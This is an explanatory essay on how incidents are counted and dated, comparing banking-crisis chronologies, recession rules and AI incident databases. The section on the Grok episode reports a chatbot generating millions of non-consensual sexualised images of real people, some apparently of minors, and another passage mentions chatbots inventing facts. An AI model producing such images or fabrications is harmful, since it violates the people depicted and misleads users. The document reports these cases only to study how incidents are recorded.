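Suppose the AI system that a bank uses to approve payments, a critical service, fails three times in five months because of the same fault. Each failure costs the bank €40,000 and affects 4% of the service's customers. Together the failures cost €120,000, which exceeds one threshold of €100,000. If each failure affected different customers, the total is 12% of customers, which exceeds another threshold of 10%. Passing two thresholds is enough to make the combined incident major. But if the failures affected the same customers every time, the total is only 4%, and the bank might not have to report anything.

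Under Barro and Ursúa's method, small falls can also add up to a disaster, but there is no time limit and the falls need not share a cause. They count the fall in Venezuelan consumption from 1982 to 1989 as one disaster. DORA's six-month limit is easier to apply, but a fault that causes one small failure every seven months will never count as recurring.

The root-cause condition is harder to apply to AI. If a chatbot gives one customer dangerous medical advice and another bad tax advice, the common cause could be the chatbot's tendency to invent facts. An engineer could just as reasonably blame two different gaps in its training data. A company that wanted to avoid reporting would have reason to choose the second, narrower explanation.

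### Counting the Grok images

Around the start of 2026, people on the social network X used xAI's chatbot Grok to turn photographs of real people into sexualised images without their consent. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) puts the total at around 3 million images between December 29, 2025 and January 9, 2026, including 23,000 that probably showed minors. The main record in the AI Incident Database (AIID) is *Incident 1329*.

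| Unit | Count |
|---|---|
| Image | About 3 million |
| Victim | Unknown |
| User | Unknown |
| Country whose authorities or government reacted | At least 7 |
| Campaign or episode | 1 |
| Product decision | 1 or more |

Even the number of images is uncertain. Grok's widely reported peak output is about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, but 3 million images in 12 days is an average of more than 10,000 an hour, which is higher than the reported peak. The two figures probably come from different definitions of a sexualised image or different samples of Grok's output.

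The number of victims could be far smaller than the number of images, because people can make hundreds of images of one person. But a single image can also have several victims. Gizmodo quotes an apology, which Grok wrote at a user's request, for an image made on December 28 of two girls who looked between 12 and 16.

It would be useful to know how many users were involved. The 3 million images could have come from 3,000 people who made 1,000 each or from a million who made three each. Banning accounts might work fairly well in the first case but would be hopeless in the second. xAI could presumably count the accounts from its own records, but outsiders can't.

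The AI Incident Database treats the affair as one incident, and one of its pages shows 28 reports attached to the record. The guide's broader phrase "traceable episode" fits the affair better than the idea of a coordinated campaign, because many of the users probably had nothing in common except the tool. The database's *Incident 1385* separately covers images of Renée Good, whom X users asked Grok to show in a bikini after her killing in Minneapolis on January 7. An editor describes it in a note as part of Incident 1329, so the database has at least two records for one episode.

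Counting by product decision gives the smallest number. The OECD's *Grok AI Image Editing Sparks Global Outcry Over Non-Consensual Sexualized Images* (2026) attributes the images to inadequate safeguards on a feature that let users edit photographs. By this count, releasing the feature without better safeguards was one failure with millions of consequences. X and xAI later added restrictions, but Reuters found that Grok was still producing such images, according to the OECD's *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026). The weak restrictions could count as a second failure or as a continuation of the first.

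The product decision is the most useful unit for preventing a repeat, because one different choice could have stopped most of the images. It would be a poor unit for police, because each image of a child may be a separate crime, and for a court working out compensation for each victim.

The count by country comes from the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which has at least nine entries on the affair. Each has a slightly different focus:

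- January 2: governments including those of France and India condemn images of minors
- January 3: the image-editing feature causes an outcry
- January 5: Malaysia and France investigate
- January 8: Indonesia blocks Grok
- January 21: Brazil and California investigate
- January 23: the estimate of 3 million images appears
- February 3: Britain's privacy regulator investigates
- February 3: Reuters finds that the restrictions have not stopped the images
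- February 10: institutions leave X

AIM's software for merging duplicates did not combine the nine entries. Most of them describe how people responded, so the seven countries are places where officials reacted, much as some lists of banking crises are really lists of rescues. Victims may well live in many other countries.

### How the length of the gap changes the count

A gap rule that started a new event only after more than seven days without an entry would have merged the nine entries into three events: January 2 to 8, January 21 to 23, and February 3 to 10. A 14-day threshold would have merged them into one.

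The count also depends on where the compiler starts measuring, as it did with the currency crashes. Suppose a company's chatbot reveals private customer data on days 1, 6, 12, 20, 27, 55, 59 and 95 of the year. The table shows how many events these eight failures count as if a new event begins only when more than the stated number of days has passed.

| Gap | Measured from the first failure in the current event | Measured from the most recent failure |
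|---|---|---|
| No merging | 8 | 8 |
| 7 days | 5 | 4 |
| 14 days | 4 | 3 |
| 30 days | 3 | 2 |
| 60 days | 2 | 1 |

If failures occur on days 1, 6 and 12, a compiler who groups failures within seven days of the first one counts two events, because day 12 falls outside that window. If the compiler measures the seven days from the most recent failure instead, all three failures count as one event, because day 12 is six days after day 6.

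No row in the table is the correct one. If the company fixed the fault on day 30 and a different fault caused the later failures, two events would be a sensible count. Two of the rules give two events, but they divide the failures in the wrong place, between days 59 and 95. A gap rule uses only dates, so it can merge unrelated failures and separate ones that share a cause. It doesn't work for harms with no distinct start. It works best as a stopgap when the cause is unknown, and if the compiler publishes the original dates, other people can try a different gap.

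Both ways of measuring the gap are misleading when failures are frequent. With a seven-day gap measured from the first failure, a chatbot can't have more than 46 events a year, even if it leaks data every hour. Measuring from the most recent failure is worse, because the count can fall as the problem grows. A chatbot that leaks data every ten days has about 36 events a year. If it starts leaking every five days, all the leaks count as one event.

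## Choosing start and end dates, and measuring agreement between lists

Gap rules rely on dates, and compilers can disagree by years about when the same event began and ended. In the 1980s and early 1990s, about 1,400 savings and loan associations failed in the United States. These were deposit-taking institutions that mainly lent money for mortgages. Three standard lists of banking crises include the episode, each with different dates:

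- Caprio and colleagues' 2005 list: 1988 to 1991
- Reinhart and Rogoff: 1984 to 1991
- Laeven and Valencia: 1988 only

Chaudron and de Haan (2014), in *Identifying and Dating Systemic Banking Crises*, tried to trace these dates back to the compilers' rules and mostly failed. Caprio and colleagues look for a banking system that has lost its net worth, and rely heavily on expert judgement. Caprio and colleagues' entry gives the number of failures and the cost of the clean-up ($180 billion, or 3% of GDP), but does not explain why the crisis starts in 1988 or ends in 1991. Reinhart and Rogoff give the same number of failures but start the crisis four years earlier.

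Under Reinhart and Rogoff's rule, a crisis can begin when an important bank fails and others follow. Chaudron and de Haan suspect that the 1984 date comes from the failure of Continental Illinois, a large bank, that May. But Continental lost its money on loans to energy companies and developing countries, while the savings and loans lost theirs on mortgages. There were also more failures in 1982 (119) than in 1984 (106).

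Laeven and Valencia call the episode a borderline case and don't explain why it starts in 1988. Its length probably comes from their rule that a crisis ends in the year before output and bank lending both start growing for at least two years in a row. If both grow from the outset, the crisis ends in the year it began.

### Comparing three lists year by year

To find out how typical this was, Chaudron and de Haan took the 99 countries that appear on all three lists and marked each year from 1976 to 2004 as a crisis year or not, which gave 2,871 country-years for each list.

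| Lists compared | Crisis years on first list | Crisis years on second list | On both | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caprio (all crises), Reinhart and Rogoff | 484 | 467 | 408 | 0.83 |
| Caprio (systemic crises only), Laeven and Valencia | 435 | 353 | 239 | 0.54 |
| Laeven and Valencia, Reinhart and Rogoff | 353 | 467 | 229 | 0.49 |

Cohen's kappa is

*κ* = (*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

where *o* is the share of cases on which two lists agree, and *e* is the share on which they would agree by chance. For the second pair, the full count is:

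| | Laeven and Valencia: crisis | Laeven and Valencia: no crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caprio: crisis | 239 | 196 | 435 |
| Caprio: no crisis | 114 | 2,322 | 2,436 |
| Total | 353 | 2,518 | 2,871 |

The lists agree on 239 crisis years and 2,322 quiet ones, so

*o* = (239 + 2,322) / 2,871 = 0.892

Caprio and colleagues mark 15.2% of all years as crises, and Laeven and Valencia mark 12.3%. If they had picked those years at random, both would have marked the same year as a crisis 1.9% of the time and as quiet 74.4% of the time. So *e* is 0.763, and

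*κ* = (0.892 − 0.763) / (1 − 0.763) = about 0.54

The two lists agree on 89% of years, but most of those are years that neither list marks as a crisis. Of the 549 years that at least one list marks as a crisis, only 44% are marked by both.

Similar totals can also hide disagreement. In the first pair, the totals differ by only 17 crisis years, but the lists disagree about 135. Of these, 76 appear only in Caprio and colleagues' list and 59 only in Reinhart and Rogoff's, so most of the differences cancel out in the totals. In an extreme case, two compilers could each count four crisis years and have none in common, if one dated a crisis from 1984 to 1987 and the other dated it from 1988 to 1991.

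The kappa of 0.83 overstates the agreement because Reinhart and Rogoff used Caprio's list as a source. Chaudron and de Haan also filled in missing dates, mostly Caprio's, by copying them from the other lists, which makes the lists look more alike. The kappa of 0.49 is low partly because one list covers only systemic crises and the other covers all crises. The kappa of 0.54 is the most informative, since both lists are meant to cover systemic crises.

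### Is it just a matter of a year?

Some of this disagreement could be trivial. If a bank fails in December and the government rescues it in January, two sensible compilers may choose different years. Širaňová and Zeleňák (2021), in *Outliers Do Matter*, tested this by comparing newer versions of the lists. Between Laeven and Valencia's list and Reinhart and Rogoff's, kappa was 0.54 for all crisis years and 0.59 for only the years in which crises began. It rose to 0.99 when they also counted starting dates one year apart as agreement.

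The last figure is too high because the calculation leaves out 45 of the 124 crises on Reinhart and Rogoff's list, all those with no match on Laeven and Valencia's even with a year's leeway. Counting them as disagreements reduces kappa to about 0.76. Allowing a year's leeway therefore improves agreement considerably, but much of the disagreement is about whether there was a crisis at all.

A few differences between lists can change a study's conclusions. Širaňová and Zeleňák also used each list to test economic warning signs that the European Commission monitors. Which signs seemed to predict banking crises often depended on a few crises that the compilers had classified differently.

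### Using bank failures to settle the dates

The NBER committee dates recessions in the United States, but no equivalent body dates banking crises. Chaudron and de Haan therefore used monthly data on failed banks. They counted the failures and compared the failed banks' losses with the equity of the whole banking sector, meaning the owners' money that absorbs losses first. They treated a month as a crisis month if the losses reached 10% of that equity, and applied this test to four crises on which the lists differed widely.

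| Crisis | Caprio | Reinhart and Rogoff | Laeven and Valencia | Months with losses above 10% of equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1988–1991 | 1984–1991 | 1988 | None |
| Japan | 1992, no end date | 1992–1997 | 1997–2001 | November 1998, March 1999, February and August 2000 |
| Norway | 1990–1993 | 1987–1993 | 1991–1993 | December 1991 to April 1992 |
| Turkey | 2000, no end date | 2000 | 2000–2001 | January and December 1999, October 2000 to July 2001, June 2002 |

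In Japan, bank failures between November 1998 and August 2000 destroyed 69% of the banking sector's equity. Reinhart and Rogoff date the Japanese crisis from 1992, when hardly any banks had failed, and have it ending before November 1998. They date Norway's crisis from a year before the first bank failures there.

The American savings and loan crisis never reached the threshold. Failures wiped out about 20% of the savings and loans' equity in both February and March 1989, but savings and loans held only a quarter of the equity of all deposit-taking institutions. Chaudron and de Haan conclude that the crisis peaked in 1989 and was not systemic. Someone who applied the same threshold to the savings and loans alone could find a crisis in the same data.

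Chaudron and de Haan judge Laeven and Valencia's list the most accurate of the three. The evidence supports this fairly well for Japan and Norway. It is weaker for the United States, where the peak came a year after Laeven and Valencia's crisis had ended, and for Turkey, where none of the compilers seems to have accounted for the heavy losses in 1999 and June 2002.

The test also somewhat favours Laeven and Valencia. Chaudron and de Haan had no direct figures for losses in Japan and Norway, so they used official financial support instead. Laeven and Valencia date crises largely by official intervention, so the two methods were likely to agree. In Norway, the starting dates differ by two months only because Laeven and Valencia use the date the support was announced and Chaudron and de Haan use the date it was paid.

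A monthly threshold is also poor at detecting slow crises. If banks lost 9% of their original equity every month for a year, they would lose all of it without any month counting as a crisis. Still, anyone can rerun the test with a different threshold, which isn't possible when a date comes from unexplained expert judgement.

### When a crisis ends

End dates are less well defined than start dates. Caprio and Klingebiel's original list had no criterion for the end of a crisis, and the 2005 version has no end date for several entries, including Japan and Turkey. Other researchers have often assumed that Japan's crisis lasted until 2002, because the entry mentions costs up to that year.

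Laeven and Valencia do have a rule, but they also cut off every crisis after five years. Almost a third of the crises in the version that Chaudron and de Haan used last exactly five years. Spain's crisis runs from 1977 to 1985 on the other two lists but ends in 1981 on Laeven and Valencia's. Mexico's ends in 1985 on their list and in 1991 or 1992 on the others. The cap keeps a few very long crises from dominating the data, but it makes the list unsuitable for studying how long crises last.

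The duration assigned to a crisis also affects its estimated cost, because economists often add up how far output fell short of its previous trend in each crisis year. If American output had been 1% below trend throughout the savings and loan crisis, the total cost would be 8% of a year's output using Reinhart and Rogoff's dates, 4% using Caprio's and 1% using Laeven and Valencia's. Measuring losses over a fixed period, such as the four years after the start, avoids the need for an end date but makes the start date matter even more.

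The choice of start date can also change which event appears to be the cause. Japan's growth slumped to 0.2% in 1993. If its banking crisis began in 1992, the crisis might have caused the slump, but if it began in 1997, the slump came first and may have helped cause the crisis.

### How AI databases choose a date

The AIID has a clearer rule for start dates than Caprio and colleagues do. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to use the first of these dates that they can establish:

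1. The date of the harmful event, such as a car crash.
2. The date of the first harm, if the harm continued over time.
3. The earliest event in a bounded series, such as the first transaction in a fraud.
4. The date of a lawsuit, complaint, recall or investigation.
5. The date of the first public report of harm.
6. The publication date of the main source, as a last resort.

Atherton and McGregor ask editors who use the fourth option to explain their choice. If editors do this, later users can tell which dates refer to harm and which to paperwork.

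The AIID's order still leaves some start dates uncertain. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a fourteen-year-old who talked to a Character.AI chatbot for several months before he killed himself. An editor could date the incident to his death or to the first conversation that harmed him. The order also covers only the start of an incident. Researchers who want to know how long harm lasted also need an end date, and they would have to decide whether harm ends when a company fixes its system, when the last victim is hurt or when the victims recover.

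AIM follows the news instead. Each day its software processes news events from one to four days earlier. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to be recorded as a separate event. In describing the method, the OECD does not specify whether an entry should carry the date of the harm or of the coverage. The nine Grok entries have dates as late as February 10, although most concern images that people made by January 9, which suggests that AIM uses the date of coverage.

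### One scandal, several possible years

The two approaches can give very different dates when harm stays hidden. Dutch tax officials wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, use the scandal as an example of unclear timing because it is uncertain when the algorithmic parts of the process came into use. The end date is also unclear, because many of the children went into foster care and the families suffered severe financial damage.

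The Dutch tax authority's risk-scoring system is usually dated to 2013. The national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of parents in 2017, the press turned the affair into a national scandal in 2018, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

| Rule | What the date would refer to | Year |
|---|---|---|
| AIID, first harm | First family wrongly accused with the algorithm's help | 2013 or soon after |
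| AIID, investigation | The ombudsman's report | 2017 |
| AIID, first public report | The ombudsman's report or the press coverage | 2017 or 2018 |
| AIID, main source | For example, an article about the resignation | 2021 |
| AIM | Any burst of coverage that mentioned AI | 2018, 2021 or both |

Officials had wrongly accused some parents before 2013, but without an algorithm those cases would fail the AIID's but-for test. Under the current order, an editor who could document an early accusation involving the algorithm should choose 2013 or soon after. Yet Paeth and colleagues cite the AIID's record under 2018, which is closer to the discovery than to the first harm. A chart of AI incidents by year could therefore place the same scandal at either end of an eight-year range, and the delay between harm and reporting would look like a change in the harm.

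### Agreement between people coding AI incidents

Several studies have checked whether people classify AI incidents in the same way, but none tested whether they date them in the same way. Jiao and colleagues collected 1,331 incidents involving children, mostly from AIM, and two researchers coded them independently. On a random sample of 150, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.73 for the kind of harm and 0.67 for the kind of failure behind it. Like kappa, alpha is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. By the usual convention, only values above 0.8 support firm conclusions. Agreement was lower still, with a kappa of 0.58, on whether to flag a case for plausible harm that the researchers could not confirm from the reports. They copied the dates from the source databases.

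An earlier study, *AI Ethics Issues in Real World* (2022), reported much higher agreement. Two people coded incidents from the AIID, and their alpha averaged 0.94. The exception was the category for AI in recruitment, at 0.43, because one coder included cases in which AI had decided to dismiss employees and the other coded those cases as supervision. A sentence in the instructions saying where dismissals belong would probably have prevented most of this disagreement.

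Mengesha and colleagues found a similar pattern in the parts of their test. People agreed fairly well on whether the harm had occurred, with average kappas of 0.80 for self-driving vehicles and 0.87 for chatbots. They agreed less on whether an incident involved the right kind of vehicle (0.67) or conversation (0.51). These averages are also rough, but they suggest that people can disagree more about the boundaries of a category than about whether the harm occurred.

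### A test for AI incident dates

Chaudron and de Haan's method would work for AI, but a grid of countries and years would be too coarse. Both databases record American incidents every year, so they would agree perfectly on the United States even if they had no cases in common. A better grid would cover one kind of harm and use smaller areas and shorter periods, such as self-driving car crashes by American state and month.

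Over two years, 50 states would give 1,200 state-months. Suppose the AIID has crashes in 40 of them and AIM in 60, with 25 in common. Observed agreement is 0.958, chance agreement is 0.92, and kappa is about 0.48. Now suppose that in ten of the 35 state-months where only AIM has a crash, the AIID records the same crash a month earlier, and AIM's date is late because the coverage was late. Correcting those ten dates alone raises kappa to about 0.69.

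To tell whether a list dates an incident late or omits it, researchers would also need to match individual entries across lists. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,705 entries from the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM without removing incidents that appeared in more than one of them. Allmendinger and colleagues did merge duplicates, so matching is feasible. Researchers could report the number of days between the two dates in each matched pair. They should also list the unmatched incidents, because leaving them out would repeat the mistake behind the kappa of 0.99.

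Two people could then independently date the same sample of incidents from the same articles, using the AIID's order. If they mostly agreed, the gap between the databases would come from the databases' different rules. If they didn't, the AIID's order would need clearer instructions.

For self-driving cars, researchers could use the mandatory American crash reports to check which database's dates are more accurate, much as Chaudron and de Haan used data on bank failures to check the dates of banking crises. The reports record when each crash happened, although some crashes appear more than once. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. For most other AI harms, the best outside evidence would be court filings or company logs, where these exist.

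## Classifying events as they happen or afterwards

Reinhart and Rogoff date the start of Norway's banking crisis to 1987, when the country's central bank was discussing only minor financial problems. A compiler who knows that Norwegian banks got into serious trouble in 1991 can easily read those problems as the start of a crisis, though few people would have done so at the time.

Hindsight can also affect which events are listed. Suppose banks in ten countries suffer similar losses. Output then falls by 8% in three of the countries and by 1% in the other seven, an average of 3.1%. Twenty years later, a compiler finds many books about the three deep slumps and almost nothing about the other seven cases, and lists the three slumps and one of the seven. The average fall on the list is 6.25%, so bank losses look about twice as damaging as they were.

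The damage from a crisis can depend on much more than its initial severity. *Why Some Times Are Different*, a study of 24 advanced economies, finds that output falls by less than 1% after a crisis if the government has fairly low debt and the central bank has room to cut interest rates. If neither is true, output falls by almost 10%. Someone who compiles a chronology mainly from remembered disasters will therefore tend to select countries that were in no position to respond.

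### Scoring crises from reports written at the time

In *New Evidence on the Aftermath of Financial Crises in Advanced Countries* (2017), Christina Romer and David Romer tried to avoid hindsight by using descriptions that economists wrote before they knew the outcome. They took these from the *Economic Outlook*, which the OECD has published twice a year since 1967, with an entry of roughly 2,000 words on each member country. They scored the entries for 24 countries from 1967 to 2012, looking for signs that banks were finding it harder or more expensive to raise money and make loans. They did not count a general rise in interest rates.

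Each country gets a score from 0 to 15 for each half-year, with 0 meaning no distress. Scores from 1 to 15 are divided into five categories of distress, each with three steps.

| Category | Scores | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Credit disruption | 1–3 | Germany, late 1974: "strains" in the banking system (2) |
| Minor crisis | 4–6 | France, early 1996: large bad debts and some government support (5) |
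| Moderate crisis | 7–9 | Sweden, early 1993: most major banks rapidly losing capital (8) |
| Major crisis | 10–12 | Japan, early 1998 (11) |
| Extreme crisis | 13–15 | Japan, late 1998: a "breakdown in the credit creation mechanism" (13) |

Later compilers forget some episodes of distress, such as Germany's in 1974. Baron and colleagues compared seven lists of banking crises, and only the Romers' includes it.

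### What the scores changed

Romer and Romer (2015) compared their scores with the two best-known lists of crises in *New Evidence on the Impact of Financial Crises in Advanced Countries*, an earlier version of the study with data up to 2007. They found distress in six of the eight crises that Laeven and Valencia list for these countries between 1970 and 2006. Reinhart and Rogoff list the same eight and 16 more.

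The dates often differ. The American savings and loan crisis already had three sets of dates, and the Romers' scores add a fourth, from early 1990 to early 1992. In Japan, distress peaked in 1998, after the crisis had ended by Reinhart and Rogoff's dating.

The Romers then estimated what happened to output after a crisis, using the same countries and the same statistical method for each list.

| List | Largest fall in GDP | How much of the fall came in the first half-year |
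|---|---|---|
| Romer and Romer, for a score of 7 | 4.2% | About three-quarters |
| Laeven and Valencia | 3.3% | About a third |
| Reinhart and Rogoff | 2.3% | Almost none |

The older lists show the smallest falls, whereas we would expect them to show the largest if hindsight had filled them with disasters. This is probably partly because Reinhart and Rogoff's 16 extra crises include many mild ones, which lower the average. Baron and colleagues found something similar when they revised the older lists using bank share prices. They had expected the older lists to exaggerate the damage, but their own list showed slightly more, largely because they had deleted entries that were never really crises.

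There is better evidence of hindsight in the dates. Crises start earlier on the older lists, so output seems to fall only gradually after they begin, rather than almost at once as it does on the Romers' list.

Reinhart and Rogoff's best-known figure, an average fall of 9.3% in output per person, comes from a different calculation. It covers a selected group of severe crises, including the American Great Depression and several crises in emerging economies. It also often counts falls in output that came before the banking trouble. In Finland, for example, most of the fall came before banks had significant problems.

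Extending the data to 2012, which brings in the global financial crisis, raised the Romers' own estimate to about 6%, or 4% with a different statistical method. Leaving out only Greece lowers the estimate by more than a percentage point. The 2017 study concludes that the older lists give broadly similar results for the same countries and years, so the choice of list matters less here than the countries and method used.

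### Did the OECD miss crises?

Baron and colleagues object that the OECD's accounts are subjective and miss some major crises, such as Spain's, which began in 1977. The Romers had checked the OECD's account of Spain against three other sources from the time: the central bank's annual reports, the International Monetary Fund's reports on the country and the *Wall Street Journal*. The Fund described no distress, and the other two mentioned only occasional mild problems.

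This is good evidence that the OECD was not careless, but it doesn't show that the OECD was right, because four sources written at the time would all miss a crisis that nobody had yet recognised. The same check contradicted the Romers on Turkey in the early 1980s, where the OECD described no distress and the other three sources all described significant distress.

The OECD can also be late to report distress. In Finland, Sweden and Turkey (in the early 2000s), the other sources described it about half a year earlier. Baron and colleagues found that bank shares had typically already fallen by 30% at least four months before the Romers' start dates. The Romers reran their analysis assuming that distress began half a year before the OECD reported it, and found a fall in output of about the same size.

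Member governments have some say in what the OECD publishes about them, so they might have toned down bad news. But the Fund's reports, which were usually confidential and often blunt, mostly agree with the OECD's.

A harder problem is that the Romers knew how each crisis had ended when they read the old reports. They published their reasons for every score, so others can at least check them. They also used a keyword search to decide which of the older entries to read closely, according to *Appendix A Extension of the Measure of Financial Distress* (2019), which extends the scores to 2017 and to six more countries. They could have missed an entry that described trouble in unusual words.

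Software could do the reading instead. *Identifying Financial Crises Using Machine Learning on Textual Data* (Chen, DeHaven and colleagues, 2023) trained models on the Romers' scores and tested them on later periods. Adding text to market data reduced both false alarms and missed crises. Official reports were better than news articles for recognising a crisis already under way, while news was better for forecasting one. Using software may not fully remove hindsight, because the models were trained on scores assigned by two people who knew how the crises had ended.

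### Waiting until the data settle

The NBER committee dates peaks and troughs in economic activity in hindsight. According to the NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure*, the committee waits until there is no doubt that a peak or trough has occurred, and until the usual data revisions allow it to choose the right month. It considers a downturn's depth, breadth and length, with no fixed formula. It has not changed a date since it was set up in 1978.

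The price is delay.

| Turning point | Date announced | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Peak, December 2007 | December 1, 2008 | 12 months |
| Trough, June 2009 | September 20, 2010 | 15 months |
| Peak, February 2020 | June 8, 2020 | 4 months |
| Trough, April 2020 | July 19, 2021 | 15 months |

The 2020 announcement was the committee's fastest, but the recession had already ended. The recession that began in 1990 had also ended by the time the committee announced it. Since 1980 the committee has taken about seven months on average to announce a peak and 15 months to announce a trough.

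The unbroken record is less impressive than it sounds, because the committee is the only judge of whether its own dates need changing.

### The Sahm rule

The American economist Claudia Sahm designed a faster rule, which could set off automatic government spending early in a recession. It uses only the unemployment rate. Let *ū*(*t*) be the average rate over the latest three months. The indicator is

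*S*(*t*) = *ū*(*t*) − the lowest *ū* in the previous 12 months

As Sahm explains in *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator*, a value of 0.50 percentage points or more signals the start of a recession.

In May, June and July 2024, American unemployment was 4.0%, 4.1% and 4.3%, an average of 4.13%. The lowest three-month average in the previous year was 3.60%, according to DatasetIQ's *The Sahm Rule Explained*. So

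*S* = 4.13 − 3.60 = 0.53

The June figure had been 0.43, so the July figure triggered the signal. On the day the July figure came out, Daniel (2024) reported in *This recession indicator is flashing red* that Sahm herself had doubts and thought this time "really could be different".

Sahm seems to have been right. In August 2026 the NBER still listed February to April 2020 as the latest recession, and by June 2026 her indicator had dropped to 0.07.

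But the signal had picked up a real weakness in hiring. In *A Year With No Jobs—But No Recession*, written in early 2026, Sahm expected revised figures to show that hiring in the summer and autumn of 2024 had been notably weaker than people then thought. The figures published the next day broadly matched her forecast. According to an update to the piece, the revision removed 898,000 jobs from the total for March 2025. In 2024, anyone who compared the signal with the job figures, which were too high, would have had good reason to dismiss it.

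The unemployment rate suits a rule like this because it barely changes after publication. Sahm notes that statisticians revise it only once a year, and only to update the seasonal adjustment. But the NBER committee distrusts the rate because it can rise before a recession, as it did from 4.4% in May 2007 to 5.0% that December, and keep rising after one ends, as it did for 15 months after the trough of March 1991.

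### False alarms and missed events

*Has the Recession Started?* (2024) reports that from 1960 to 2022 the rule detected all nine American recessions, on average 2.1 months after they began, and gave no false alarms. The paper also proposes a rule that adds data on job vacancies and cuts the average delay to 0.8 months.

However, the choice of starting year makes the rule look more reliable than it is. *Recession Detection in Japan using Labor Market Data* (2026) finds that the rule gave false alarms in the United States in 1934, 1947 and 1959, the last just before the perfect run begins. In Japan, the rule detected only four of 11 recessions.

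The Japanese study also searched for better rules and found 1,844,564 that fitted the country's past recessions perfectly. One of them signals recessions more than 17 years early on average, so a perfect fit to old data is weak evidence by itself that a rule works. American results are more encouraging. In *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests* (2025), 1,917 of the 1,974 rules that were perfect on data up to 1984 were still perfect 30 years and three recessions later.

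Anyone who has to classify AI incidents quickly faces the same trade-off. The table illustrates it with a hypothetical regulator who receives 200 reports in a year, 20 of which will turn out to be serious. The first number in each cell is how many reports fall there if the regulator decides after a week, and the second is how many if the regulator waits six months.

| | Turns out serious | Turns out minor |
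|---|---|---|
| Classified as serious | 16, then 19 | 36, then 4 |
| Classified as minor | 4, then 1 | 144, then 176 |

After a week, 52 reports are classified as serious, but only 16 really are. After six months, 23 are classified as serious and 19 really are, so waiting reduces both false alarms and missed events.

Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how much damage incidents do in the meantime. Suppose a false alarm costs $1 million and a missed serious incident costs $10 million. Deciding after a week costs $76 million (36 false alarms and four misses). Deciding after six months costs $14 million, plus whatever damage the 19 serious incidents do while the regulator waits. If that damage averages more than about $3.3 million per incident, the regulator should decide after a week, despite being wrong more often.

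The regulator can also lower the threshold for calling a report serious after a week. This would catch some of the four missed incidents but add to the false alarms.

### When the past changes

Even a careful real-time judgement can prove wrong when the data are later revised. In the summer of 2011, American statisticians found that output had fallen much further in the recession of 2007–09 than they had first estimated.

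A judgement can also change even if the data are not corrected. Economists often look for credit booms by measuring how far lending, as a share of GDP, is above its trend. In 2011 Rochelle Edge and Ralf Meisenzahl compared real-time estimates of this gap for the United States with later ones. The revisions were as large as the gap itself and came mostly from changes in the estimated trend, not from corrections to the lending or GDP figures.

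For example, suppose lending is 110% of GDP in year 3 and 125% in year 4, and an economist takes the trend to be the average of each year and its neighbours. At the end of year 4 there is no year 5 yet, so the trend is 117.5% and the gap is 7.5 points, which looks like a boom. If lending then rises to 140% in year 5, the trend for year 4 becomes 125% and the gap disappears, even though the lending figure for year 4 hasn't changed. If lending instead falls back to 110%, the gap for year 4 grows to 10 points.

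Testing a warning rule on today's data therefore uses information that nobody had at the time. For this reason, Sahm publishes a real-time version of her indicator, calculated each month from the unemployment figures available that month.

### How AI records change

AI incident records change for more reasons than economic data do. The first reports of an incident may name the wrong system or miss most of the victims. Some laws give companies only days to report, so their first accounts are almost inevitably incomplete.

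Later reporting sometimes undermines the claim that AI was involved in an incident. Atherton and McGregor give the examples of a forged forensic report and a disputed deepfake. In such cases, they tell editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID) to revise the record and, if necessary, reclassify it or remove it from the incident collection.

Editors also add incidents long after they happened, so the total for a past year can keep growing. A company's total can change even when no incident is added or removed. For example, it goes up when an editor merges two entries for the same company that were spelled differently.

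Atherton and McGregor also warn editors about hindsight. A later recall or verdict can make a danger seem to have been obvious all along, so they ask editors to preserve the order of events and distinguish what people knew at each stage. This is good advice but hard to follow in a description of about 500 characters, especially one that editors may rewrite when important new facts appear.

AIM's software is likely to treat later articles about an incident as a separate event, so a correction published months afterwards may create a new entry and leave the old one unchanged.

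### Estimating what is still missing

Late entries make recent months look safer than they were. Nowcasting, which means estimating the present from incomplete data, can partly correct for this. If a compiler knows what share of incidents usually reaches the database within a given time, then

estimated total = incidents recorded so far / share usually recorded by now

Suppose a compiler makes this calculation at the end of June.

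| Month of incident | Recorded so far | Share usually recorded by now | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 45 | 90% | 50 |
| April | 42 | 70% | 60 |
| June | 28 | 40% | 70 |

The recorded numbers fall by more than a third between January and June, while the estimates rise by 40%. A newspaper that used the recorded numbers could report that AI was getting safer when it was probably getting more dangerous.

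The newest estimate is the least certain. If the usual share for June is really 50%, the total is 56, and if it is 30%, the total is 93. The method also assumes that the delay stays the same. If editors get a tool that lets them add incidents twice as fast, the compiler will mistake the faster work for a rise in incidents. Nowcasting also leaves out incidents that nobody will ever report, because it can only estimate those that will eventually reach the database.

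To use the method, a compiler needs to know how long past incidents took to appear in the records. Researchers have measured this delay for driverless cars, but for most kinds of AI harm, someone would first have to work it out from old copies of a database.

### Keeping old versions

Economists use the term "vintage" for a dataset as it stood on a particular date. They save vintages so that they can see what a government knew when it made a decision, test a forecasting rule using only the data available at the time, and measure how much first estimates usually change. Statistical agencies label early figures as preliminary so that readers know to expect revisions.

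AI databases do some of this. The AIID publishes exports of its data, and each export is a vintage. Atherton and McGregor describe the exports mainly as a tool for audits, searches and recovery, but they also tell researchers who analyse companies and systems to record the date of the export they used. The AIID also stores the publication date of every article attached to an incident, so a researcher can exclude articles published after a given day and reconstruct roughly what the public knew by then. An incident's title, description and tags reflect the latest edit, so their earlier versions are harder to reconstruct without an old export.

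Editors can add a note saying when they created a record or describing a later investigation or correction, but these notes are optional. The editorial guide has version numbers, which help to show whether a change in the data came from a change in the rules.

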